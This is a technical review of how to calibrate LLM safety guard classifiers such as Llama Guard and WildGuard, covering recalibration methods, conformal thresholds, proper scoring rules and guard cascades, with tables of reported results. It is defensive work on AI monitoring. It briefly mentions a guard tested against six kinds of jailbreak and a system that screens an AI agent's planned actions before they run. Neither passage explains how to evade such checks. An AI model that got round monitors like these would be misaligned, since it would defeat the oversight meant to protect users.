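Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the verdicts' probabilities as bias. To correct for this bias, the method divides each verdict's probability on a text by that verdict's probability on the blank input, then renormalises. This is equivalent to subtracting the blank input's log-odds from the text's log-odds.

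Llama Guard assigns "safe" a probability of 75.5 percent on a blank prompt, so the log-odds of "unsafe" are −1.13. Contextual calibration therefore adds 1.13 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt. If Llama Guard had given the question about picking the lock on a shed its score of 0.23, calibration would raise that score to 0.48.

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank input should score 0.5. That makes sense for a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a blank message to a chatbot is harmless. WildGuard therefore seems right to give it a 99.5 percent probability of being "safe", yet because of that score the method adds 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt. Any prompt whose original "unsafe" score was above 0.005 is then classified as unsafe.

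| Method | Labels | Fault it can correct | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | some | log-odds stretched by a common factor | a lean towards one verdict |
| Platt scaling | some | stretching and a lean | distortion that changes along the scale |
| Isotonic regression | many | any distortion that keeps the texts in order | none of these, but it merges scores |
| Contextual calibration | none | a lean, if the blank input reveals it | stretching |

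In theory, temperature scaling alone can correct the way DPO stretches a calibrated guard's log-odds. None of the four methods can restore a lost ranking or separate the tied scores that some reasoning guards give.

### What happened to nine guards

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and contextual calibration on the nine guards whose ECE they had measured. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to every other dataset. They conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses.

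For prompts, the averages over all seven datasets support this for four of the six guards. But two of the datasets contain only harmful prompts, so any shift towards "unsafe" improves the results on them. The right half of the table excludes both, as well as XSTest, which would favour temperature scaling.

| Guard | ECE, seven sets | Temperature | Contextual | ECE, four sets | Temperature | Contextual |
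|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 35.7% |

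On the four remaining datasets, contextual calibration clearly helps only Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis-Guard. It makes Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard worse. These are the three guards that give a blank prompt at least a 90 percent probability of being safe, so the method treats a correct prediction as bias and adjusts their scores to offset it.

The results for responses follow a similar pattern.

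| Guard | ECE before | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
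| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |

Temperature scaling works best for six of the nine guards, but most of its gains are small. It made MD-Judge's calibration worse, which isn't surprising because that guard wasn't overconfident.

Liu and colleagues also tested batch calibration, which replaces the blank input with the guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. On prompts, it did worse than contextual calibration for most guards. It would be a poor choice for ordinary traffic, because a guard that correctly gives only 1 percent of texts a high score would look heavily biased towards "safe".

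The gains were small partly because the temperature was fitted on texts unlike those in the test sets. In a further test, Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training set and measured ECE on that dataset's test set.

| Guard and task | ECE before | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on 100 WildGuardMix items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
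| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred labels of the right kind helped much more than XSTest's 450. Even so, the ECE on prompts stayed above 16 percent, probably because Llama Guard's "safe" verdicts were much less reliable than its "unsafe" ones. On this test set it missed 61 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of harmless ones, so its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93 percent of the time and its "safe" verdicts about 67 percent. Temperature scaling has to lower confidence in both verdicts by the same rule. Platt scaling adds an intercept, which could have raised the harm probability of the "safe" verdicts, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

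### When one temperature isn't enough

Hu fitted a separate temperature for each of six general-purpose models acting as moderators, using half of about 1,400 labelled items and testing on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 19.8 to 3.5 percent. Hu concludes that a deployment can get calibrated thresholds this way.

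That seems too optimistic for at least one of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items, so only about 52 percent of its "unsafe" verdicts on this balanced set were right. Its ECE was still 11.8 percent after scaling with a temperature of 9.0, so recalibrating a model that labels nearly everything unsafe also requires an intercept to shift its scores.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if a model's confidence is always above one half but its accuracy is below one half, no temperature can bring its ECE below one half minus the accuracy. Shen tested 11 small models on two sets of quiz questions, using 200 questions to fit each recalibration map. Each model wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer. In 8 of the 22 pairings of model and question set, temperature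 scaling left the ECE within a percentage point of this limit. For Gemma3-1B on school science, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 68.7 to 26.2 percent, while Platt scaling reduced it to 3.0 percent.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling reduced ECE by about the same amount. Platt scaling kept every distinct confidence level, but isotonic regression cut the number from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one. A guard's token probabilities have far more distinct values, so this loss would usually matter less. It could still hurt an operator with few labels, because isotonic regression might assign the same value to all the scores around the threshold.

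Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *NEXUS*, with only 60 calibration items. Their system checks an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. It includes a small logistic regression that scores each plan's risk from features such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.5% | 0.051 |
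| Platt scaling | 1.3% | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.2% | 0.038 |

They chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit on so few items. They also write that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE. Their table contradicts this, but 128 test items are too few to distinguish 1.2 from 1.3 percent. The concern about overfitting is reasonable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same advice for reward models, noting that isotonic regression can correct oddly shaped miscalibration but needs more data.

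NEXUS is weak evidence that recalibration improves safety decisions. When Hossain and colleagues moved the thresholds, the system still caught 94.2 percent of unsafe plans, because fixed rules caught them. The score mostly affected whether the system blocked a plan or asked the user to confirm it.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports the most encouraging results for guards. Its 18 guards originally had an ECE of 6 to 28 percent, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression brought this below 2.5 percent in most cases. This is far better than Liu and colleagues achieved, probably because the methods were fitted on texts like those in the test, and because two of the three can correct a bias toward one label as well as overconfidence or underconfidence. An operator should expect results closer to Liu and colleagues' if the labels come from a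 public benchmark and the scores from real users.

### Cascades of guards

The same study used the corrected scores to save money with a cascade, which runs a small guard on every text and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger guard. With guards of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the cascade came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cut inference cost by 55 percent. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every text accounts for 25 of the remaining 45 percent, which leaves enough to send about one text in five to the larger guard.

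*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim. Small distilled guards often do worse on hard examples, so it makes sense to reserve the large guard for those.

For an operator with a low threshold, the uncertain texts are those that score close to the threshold. Cascades commonly send the larger guard the texts whose verdicts have low confidence, which are those scoring near 0.5. With a threshold of 0.048, a text at 0.4 is an easy decision, because blocking it would be a mistake only if the small guard's score were at least eight times too high. A text at 0.05 is a close call, but its "safe" verdict has a confidence of 95 percent, so the usual rule would not send it to the larger guard. A better rule might send every text that scores between 0.02 and 0.15.

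Recalibration is more useful here than in Kotte's system, where it couldn't change the order of the queries. The operator needs to know where 0.02 and 0.15 lie on the small guard's scale, and the two guards' scores must mean the same thing if they share a threshold. The accuracy figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts a miss and a wrongful block equally. Expected loss is a better basis for comparing the cascade with the large guard.

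### A procedure for operators

1. Fix everything that affects the score, including the guard's version, the policy in the prompt and the numerical precision. Save log-odds, not probabilities. Any later change means starting again.
2. Label a random sample of a few hundred texts and fit Platt scaling to get a rough idea of where the threshold falls on the guard's own scale.
3. Label many more texts from around that point, because a random sample will contain few of them. Weight each text by the number of texts it stands for. If people label one text in 10 near the threshold and one in 1,000 elsewhere, each text from elsewhere counts 100 times as much in the fit.
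4. Set aside part of the labelled texts for testing and fit the map on the rest. Start with Platt scaling, and switch to isotonic regression only if it gives a clearly lower log loss on texts that weren't used to fit it.
5. Set the threshold from the costs, using the corrected scores.
6. In the test set, take the texts whose corrected scores are close to the threshold and count how many are harmful.

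The last step, checking the corrected scores on test texts near the threshold, matters most. If 20 of 400 test texts with corrected scores around 0.05 are harmful, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 3.1 to 7.6 percent. The threshold then suits an operator who considers missing a harmful text between 12 and 31 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That range is probably narrow enough, since most operators can estimate this ratio only roughly. If the share were 15 percent, the operator would need to refit the map that corrects the scores.

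When labels are scarce, cross-fitting avoids the need to hold out a separate test set. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides the data into ten parts and corrects the scores in each part with a map fitted on the other nine. It chooses and tests thresholds in the same way.

Shen notes that Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the texts in the same order, so the operator can use one set of labels both to fit the scaling and to choose a threshold by a statistical test. This doesn't work for isotonic regression, because which scores it merges depends on the labels.

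Operators should fit a separate map for each harm category if they have the data. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on questions that invite common misconceptions. A single temperature for both would have been badly wrong on at least one. For rare categories, a reasonable compromise is to share one slope across all categories and fit only the intercept separately, because fitting one parameter takes fewer labels than fitting two. Prompts and responses also need separate maps.

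A fitted map can also give a more stable low threshold than a direct search for the threshold with the lowest loss. In the worked example, only seven harmful texts scored below 0.1, and a direct search would depend heavily on them, whereas Platt scaling uses all 322 texts. That helps if the true relationship is close to a straight line in log-odds but misleads otherwise, so the final check has to use texts near the threshold.

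### Bounding the error rate instead

Conformal methods skip the probabilities. The operator names an error rate, and the method finds a threshold that respects it, whatever the scores mean.

Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 5 percent of harmful texts and has 200 labelled harmful ones. Setting the threshold so that exactly 10 of the 200 fall below it would be slightly too loose, because the threshold was chosen to suit those 200. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, adds one imaginary worst case to the sample. For misses, the rule is

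(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With n = 200, nine misses give 10/201, or 4.98 percent, so the rule allows at most nine. The operator therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 harmful texts, even zero misses would break the rule, so the only safe setting is to block everything.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over both the new text and the random draw of calibration texts. An operator draws only one sample and sets one threshold from it. In this example, the true miss rate of that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 8.4 percent, and about 45 percent of operators who followed the procedure would have a miss rate above 5 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a smaller spread in their own tests. When they marked tumours in medical images with a 10 percent limit on missed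 pixels, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

An operator who wants to be 95 percent sure of staying below 5 percent can allow only four misses in 200. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, argue for this stronger kind of bound. They limit the share of bad outcomes among the cases that a system routes to a surrogate model, much as a guard operator might limit the share of harmful texts among those allowed. Their search starts from the most permissive threshold and accepts the first one that passes a test. They say this needs no correction for testing many thresholds, but the principle they cite applies to a search that starts from the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. In their version, each threshold tested could pass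 by chance. Shen's procedure uses the same test and does correct for testing many thresholds, but it approved a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations with a limit of 20 percent wrong answers, and for none with a limit of 10 percent.

Uddin and colleagues also tested how much calibration matters for such bounds. Recalibration cut ECE from 18 to 6 percent but changed the share of cases handled with few resources by at most 2.5 percentage points, because that share depended almost entirely on how the scores ranked the cases.

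The same idea can limit wrongful blocks, using only harmless texts. *ConformalGuard* compares this method with picking thresholds on a validation set. With a target of 1 percent, the validation-set threshold for Claude flagged 4.0 percent of harmless emails, and the conformal threshold flagged 0.8 percent. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, since the validation set had 1,705 harmless emails. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so the software may have placed the threshold on a score that many harmless emails shared. An operator could avoid this by counting how many harmless emails have the same score as the threshold.

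All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration texts and the new text is equally likely. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this, but many labelled collections don't. If reviewers only look at texts that the guard has blocked, every labelled harmful text scores above the old threshold, so that threshold will appear to miss nothing. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break the assumption, but both fitted maps and conformal thresholds can fail when traffic changes.

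Conformal risk control also can't minimise cost directly, because it needs a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. The number of misses meets this condition, but the total cost can rise because a stricter guard blocks more harmless texts. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. An operator who knows the cost of each error therefore needs either calibrated scores or a direct search on labelled traffic, while one who has to meet a fixed limit on missed harm needs neither.

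## Training guards with proper scoring rules

Recalibration corrects a guard's scores after training. A developer can also train the guard with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the guard reports the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are the two best-known examples.

### Why they reward the true probability

Suppose that a share q of texts of some kind are harmful, and the guard gives each of them a harm probability of p. The expected log loss is

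−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The minimum is therefore at p = q. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is also lowest at p = q. If q = 0.2, a guard that reports 0.2 has an expected log loss of 0.50 and an expected Brier score of 0.160. A guard that reports 0.01 does worse on both, at 0.93 and 0.196.

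Some sensible-looking losses lack this property. The absolute difference between p and the label has an expected value of q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so the best report is 0 for any q below one half. A reward for correct verdicts has the same flaw, which is why training on it makes the reported harm probability jump from 0 to 1 as q passes one half.

### What each rule assumes about thresholds

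If an operator assigns a loss of t to a wrongful block and 1 − t to a miss, the block threshold under Elkan's rule is t / (t + 1 − t) = t, so each threshold between 0 and 1 corresponds to one ratio of the two losses. A weighted sum of the operator's losses across all thresholds is a proper scoring rule, and the weights determine which one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) credits Schervish (1989) with this decision-based interpretation and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with extending it beyond two outcomes.

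The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, and log loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). A harmful text with score p is a miss at every threshold above p, so its total loss is

Brier score: ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²

Log loss: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ₚ¹ dt / t = −log p.

Both match the usual formulas. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 for the Brier score, which doesn't affect comparisons between guards.)

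| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Threshold | Weight in the Brier score | Weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 2 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 2 | 102 |

Log loss therefore stresses extreme thresholds. On the log-odds scale, it weights all thresholds equally.

Suppose one guard reports 0.001 for texts with a true harm probability of 0.05, and another reports 0.55 for texts with a true probability of 0.6. The Brier score penalises the two errors almost equally, but log loss penalises the first 29 times as much. Log loss is the better match for an operator with a cost ratio of 100. Relying on the first guard, this operator would allow texts at an expected cost of 5 each, when blocking them would cost 0.95. The second guard's error wouldn't change any of this operator's decisions.

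Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of 0.5. For texts with a true harm probability of 0.2, every score below 0.5 gives the same accuracy, so a developer who trains for accuracy or uses it to choose the final checkpoint gets no information about the probabilities. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the true probability if its weight is positive at almost every threshold. Researchers seldom report such rules. In an automated survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, Flores and colleagues found the Brier score in under 15 percent and log loss in under 5 percent.

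The link to thresholds also helps operators who can set the threshold but can't see the score because the vendor hides it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that the loss at a given threshold depends only on whether the score reaches it. An operator can therefore draw a random threshold for each labelled text and record the loss from the guard's decision. Doubling the average loss gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score.

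### Weighting the thresholds an operator expects to use

An operator who is unsure of the exact cost ratio may still know that it lies between 10 and 50, which puts the threshold between a = 0.020 and b = 0.091. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that count only thresholds in such a range, and provide a Python package, briertools, that computes them.

For log loss, scores below a become a and scores above b become b, which gives an adjusted score p′. The loss is then log(b / p′) for a harmful text and log((1 − a) / (1 − p′)) for a harmless one. With this range, the loss is at most 1.53 for a harmful text and at most 0.076 for a harmless one.

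This version is better for comparing finished guards than for training them. If a guard gives a harmful text a score of 0.0001, the loss is the same as for a score of 0.019, so there is no gradient to correct the mistake. A developer can avoid this by adding the restricted loss to ordinary log loss. The sum is still proper, and its weight is positive everywhere.

Multiplying the loss on harmful texts by 20 changes the optimal score for a text with true harm probability q from q to 20q / (20q + 1 − q). A text with a harm probability of 0.2 therefore gets a score of 0.83. The weighting adds log 20, or 3.0, to every text's log-odds. A threshold of 0.5 then suits an operator who considers missing a harmful text 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, but the operator has to subtract 3.0 from the log-odds to recover the probability of harm.

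### Log loss on the verdict token

The simplest way to train a guard with a proper scoring rule is to use SFT on the verdict token. Yaldiz and colleagues compared this with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, then tested them on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest. The table gives averages over the three sizes.

| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI | ECE, OpenAI | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
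|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 19.3% | 79.8% | 18.9% |
| SFT | 86.5% | 4.2% | 83.0% | 9.0% |
| GRPO | 88.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 15.3% |
| GRPO with a verdict loss | 88.9% | 7.6% | 85.4% | 10.3% |

SFT gave the lowest ECE, but its accuracy was about two points lower than GRPO's. Unlike the SFT models, the GRPO models reasoned before giving their verdicts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of reasoning.

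The last row is Yaldiz and colleagues' own method. It applies GRPO to the reasoning and a log loss to the verdict token. The log loss pushes the probability of a correct verdict towards 1, but when the verdict is wrong, it pushes the two labels towards equal probability so that the verdict doesn't flip and contradict the reasoning.

This verdict loss isn't proper. If verdicts of some kind are right with probability r, the loss is lowest when the confidence is halfway between r and 1, so verdicts that are right 80 percent of the time would get a confidence of 90 percent. At the accuracies in the table, a guard that reached this optimum would have an ECE of at least 5.6 percent on OpenAI's dataset and 7.3 percent on XSTest. The measured values are somewhat higher. Using the true label as the target in both cases would make the loss proper. The verdict would then contradict the reasoning only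 where similar reasoning is wrong more often than right.

### A final supervised stage

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. Their evidence is the SFT run described earlier, which started from a chat model already trained with GRPO. They didn't apply SFT to their own DPO or GRPO models, so the test doesn't show how much of a particular preference-tuning gain SFT would preserve.

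If the model writes more than a verdict, the choice of training answers affects its accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the original solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent because those solutions were written in a different style from the model's own. When they used correct solutions sampled from the model itself, accuracy rose to 94.6 percent.

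If the developer of a reasoning guard keeps only reasoning that led to the right verdict, the guard again learns that its verdict always follows from its reasoning. The developer should also keep mistaken reasoning, put the correct label after it, and apply the loss only to the verdict token. The guard can then learn how often its reasoning leads to the wrong verdict. Xie and colleagues similarly mixed right and wrong solutions in their yes-or-no questions about correctness.

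Xiao and colleagues, who measured overconfidence in four chat models, tested a final supervised training stage. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning applies log loss to the answer letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. A second version adds a penalty on calibration error and also trains the model to predict the question text, which raises accuracy much further.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, first version | ECE, second version | Accuracy before | Accuracy, first version | Accuracy, second version |
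|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

The first version improved both measures for every model. Classwise ECE checks the probability of each option, so it is closer to what a block threshold uses. By that measure, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for all four models on these questions, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four on the school science questions, which weren't part of the training data.

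Xiao and colleagues explain the second version's higher ECE with a theoretical limit. They note that any model more accurate than the best perfectly calibrated model must have some calibration error. This follows from the definition, and a guard developer can't use it to find where the limit lies. The extra accuracy also did not carry over to the school science questions, where the two versions were within about 1.5 points of each other.

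One of their control experiments shows why a developer shouldn't train on calibration error alone. When the model was trained with only the calibration penalty, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell to nearly zero, but its accuracy fell to 25 percent, the same as random guessing among four options. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model can minimise it by giving every question the same uninformative answer.

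### A scoring rule in the reward

A guard that answers in one word doesn't need reinforcement learning to train with a scoring rule, because SFT can compute the loss directly from the verdict probability. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the guard reasons first and then states its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give such a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence.

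Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right as its confidence. If an answer is right with probability r, the best confidence is r, and the expected reward is r − r(1 − r) = r², which grows with r. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, avoids any Brier loss but earns a reward of 0.

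Log loss doesn't guarantee that the answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward. If an answer is right with probability r = 0.5 and the guard reports that confidence honestly, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. A guard with only two verdicts mostly avoids this problem. If "unsafe" is right with probability r, then "safe" is right with probability 1 − r, and the expected log loss of an honest confidence is the same for both. The likelier verdict therefore still earns more, provided the developer penalises any other output.

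Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding the Brier term to a reward for correct answers lowered ECE from 37 to 3 percent and accuracy from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On six other datasets, ECE was still 21 percent with the Brier term, compared with 46 percent without it.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports less success in several attempts with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. SFT from the same checkpoint reached an ECE of 3.1 percent. The reinforcement learning runs had little tuning, so the method could still work on that model.

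A lack of variety in the sampled outputs may explain such failures. Reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that the model already produces. If almost every sampled output states a confidence near 0.9, there are few outputs with an honest low confidence to reward. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same lack of variety in verdict probabilities. On moderation prompts, between 95 and 99.8 percent of the outputs they sampled from untrained models had a verdict probability above 0.99.

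### Preference pairs that differ only in confidence

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) use DPO to correct a model's stated confidence. The model writes long factual answers as lists of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They check the claims against retrieved evidence, then have a larger model rewrite the confidence numbers and the reasoning about them while leaving the claims unchanged. They use the corrected version as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one. In a later stage, they train the model for factual accuracy but exclude the confidence tokens from the update.

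They chose pairs because, in their experience, a Brier reward under GRPO gives a weak signal for long answers. Sampled answers contain different claims, so their rewards differ mostly because of the claims rather than the confidence.

On FactBench, the DPO stage improved how well confidence separated true claims from false ones, with AUROC rising from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE barely changed, from 15.7 to 15.9 percent. On a set of biographies, claim accuracy rose from 49.2 to 64.7 percent and ECE fell from 43.8 to 19.5 percent, though the untrained model's ECE was only 12.4 percent.

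These pairs don't amount to a proper scoring rule. The larger model raises the confidence of claims that turned out true and lowers that of claims that turned out false. If 70 percent of claims of some kind are true, most pairs favour a high number, and DPO pushes the trained model towards writing one every time. For a guard, it would be safer to set the preferred number to the measured share of harmful texts among similar texts.

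### Two guards built for calibration

*UniGuard* describes a small guard trained on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The training combines log loss with a calibration penalty, which compares the guard's confidence in one format with the average probability it gives the correct label in other formats of the same case. The penalty is twice as large when confidence is more than 0.05 above this average as when it is equally far below.

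The next table gives averages over three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the guard's training data. The Thermometer method trains a second model to choose the temperature.

| Version | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| With the calibration penalty | 68.7 | 7.9% |
| Without it | 69.2 | 30.0% |
| Temperature scaling instead | 68.5 | 18.5% |
| Thermometer instead | 68.6 | 10.2% |

The penalty greatly improved calibration and seems to have lowered F1 by half a point, though that drop may be noise. On the benchmark responsible for the drop, F1 was 66.8 without the penalty and 64.7 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, so the 2.1-point gap must come from something else, such as separate training runs.

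When the guard could defer uncertain cases, the calibrated version decided far more cases itself. But its F1 on the cases it decided was lower, for example 75.0 against 87.5 on the agent benchmark, because they included harder ones.

UniGuard's penalty isn't a scoring rule, because its target comes from the guard's own probabilities on training cases. If the guard memorised those cases in every format, the target would be close to 1 and the penalty would vanish, however often the guard was wrong on new texts. The penalty's asymmetry also discourages overconfidence in "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike, so it doesn't reflect the different weights the operator gives to misses and wrongful blocks.

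*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) trained a guard to predict from the first few tokens of a chatbot's reply whether the full reply will be harmful. The chatbot wrote 16 continuations of each opening, and a judge model labelled each one. The training target was the share labelled unsafe. If 4 of 16 continuations are unsafe, log loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.25, so the guard learns to predict the probability of harm instead of a single hard label.

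After ten tokens, ProbGuard's average ECE across three chatbots and three datasets was 3.7 percent, and its average Brier score was 0.029. The best of 13 other methods, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, had 13.1 percent and 0.142. The comparison favours ProbGuard because its training targets came from the same judge and procedure as the test targets, while the existing guards were trained to judge the text they were given. The Brier scores are also not comparable with those in other papers, because Huang and colleagues measure the distance to the estimated share rather than to an outcome of 0 or 1. This removes the part of the score that even a perfect forecast would have.

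The judge's errors limit how low the threshold can usefully be set. On one dataset, the judge wrongly labelled 5.8 percent of harmless replies as unsafe and caught 94.4 percent of harmful ones. If those rates applied to every opening, an opening with a true risk of 1 percent would get an average target of 6.7 percent, and a threshold of 4.8 percent would block almost everything.

Huang and colleagues give an F1 for the judge but none for the guard, so we can't tell how many correct verdicts the guard loses through calibration. In tests with six kinds of jailbreak, at most 1 percent of attacks of each kind succeeded against the largest version of the guard. Those tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't show how often the guard blocks harmless replies.

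### Why guards trained on log loss are still overconfident

The proof that log loss rewards true probabilities concerns the expected loss over all texts of a kind, but developers minimise the loss on a limited set of labelled examples. A guard trained this way can still be overconfident, as six of the nine supervised guards in Liu and colleagues' study were.

A large model can memorise its training examples and become overconfident, so its loss on new texts rises while its training loss keeps falling. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the quality of some confidence scores can drop considerably from one epoch of fine-tuning to the next, while that of others improves. Developers should therefore stop training when log loss on held-out texts starts to rise. F1 may still be improving at that point, so choosing the checkpoint by F1 can produce an overconfident guard.

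Hard labels cause a different error, which more data doesn't fix. Suppose three annotators vote on each text and the developer keeps only the majority label. If 20 percent of all annotators would call a text harmful, a majority of three will do so only 10.4 percent of the time, and a perfectly trained guard outputs 0.104. For a text that 5 percent would call harmful, it outputs 0.007. An operator who wants to block whenever at least 4.8 percent of annotators would object, and sets the threshold at 0.048, will block only when at least about 13 percent would object. Training on the share of votes avoids this without extra labelling.

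Label smoothing is a cruder remedy because it replaces a target of 1 with the same slightly lower number for every text, whether clear or ambiguous. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, it reduced ECE only from 19.5 to 19.0 percent for the Llama model and from 15.6 to 10.1 percent for Olmo.

The label frequencies a guard learns from its training data may not match those of the texts it later classifies. In Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison, ECE after SFT was more than twice as high on XSTest as on the dataset the training examples came from.

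## When traffic, attacks or base rates change

A guard's calibration depends on the texts it receives, so it can fail even if the guard's weights stay the same. Suppose half the texts in a labelled set are harmful, and 90 percent of the texts scoring 0.9 are harmful. The other 10 percent are harmless but look dangerous. In traffic with 99 harmless texts for every harmful one, harmless texts would outnumber harmful ones at that score by 11 to 1.

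### Correcting for a new base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a given score are the product of two ratios. The first is how often harmful texts get that score, divided by how often harmless texts do. The second is the number of harmful texts in the traffic divided by the number of harmless ones. If only the base rate changes, only the second ratio changes. On the log-odds scale, the operator adds the new base rate's log-odds and subtracts the old one's:

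L_new = L + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_cal / (1 − π_cal)),

where π_cal is the base rate in the calibration set and π_new is the base rate in deployment. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. A half-harmful calibration set contributes 0 and traffic that is 1 percent harmful contributes −4.60, so L_new is −2.40 and the corrected score is 0.083.

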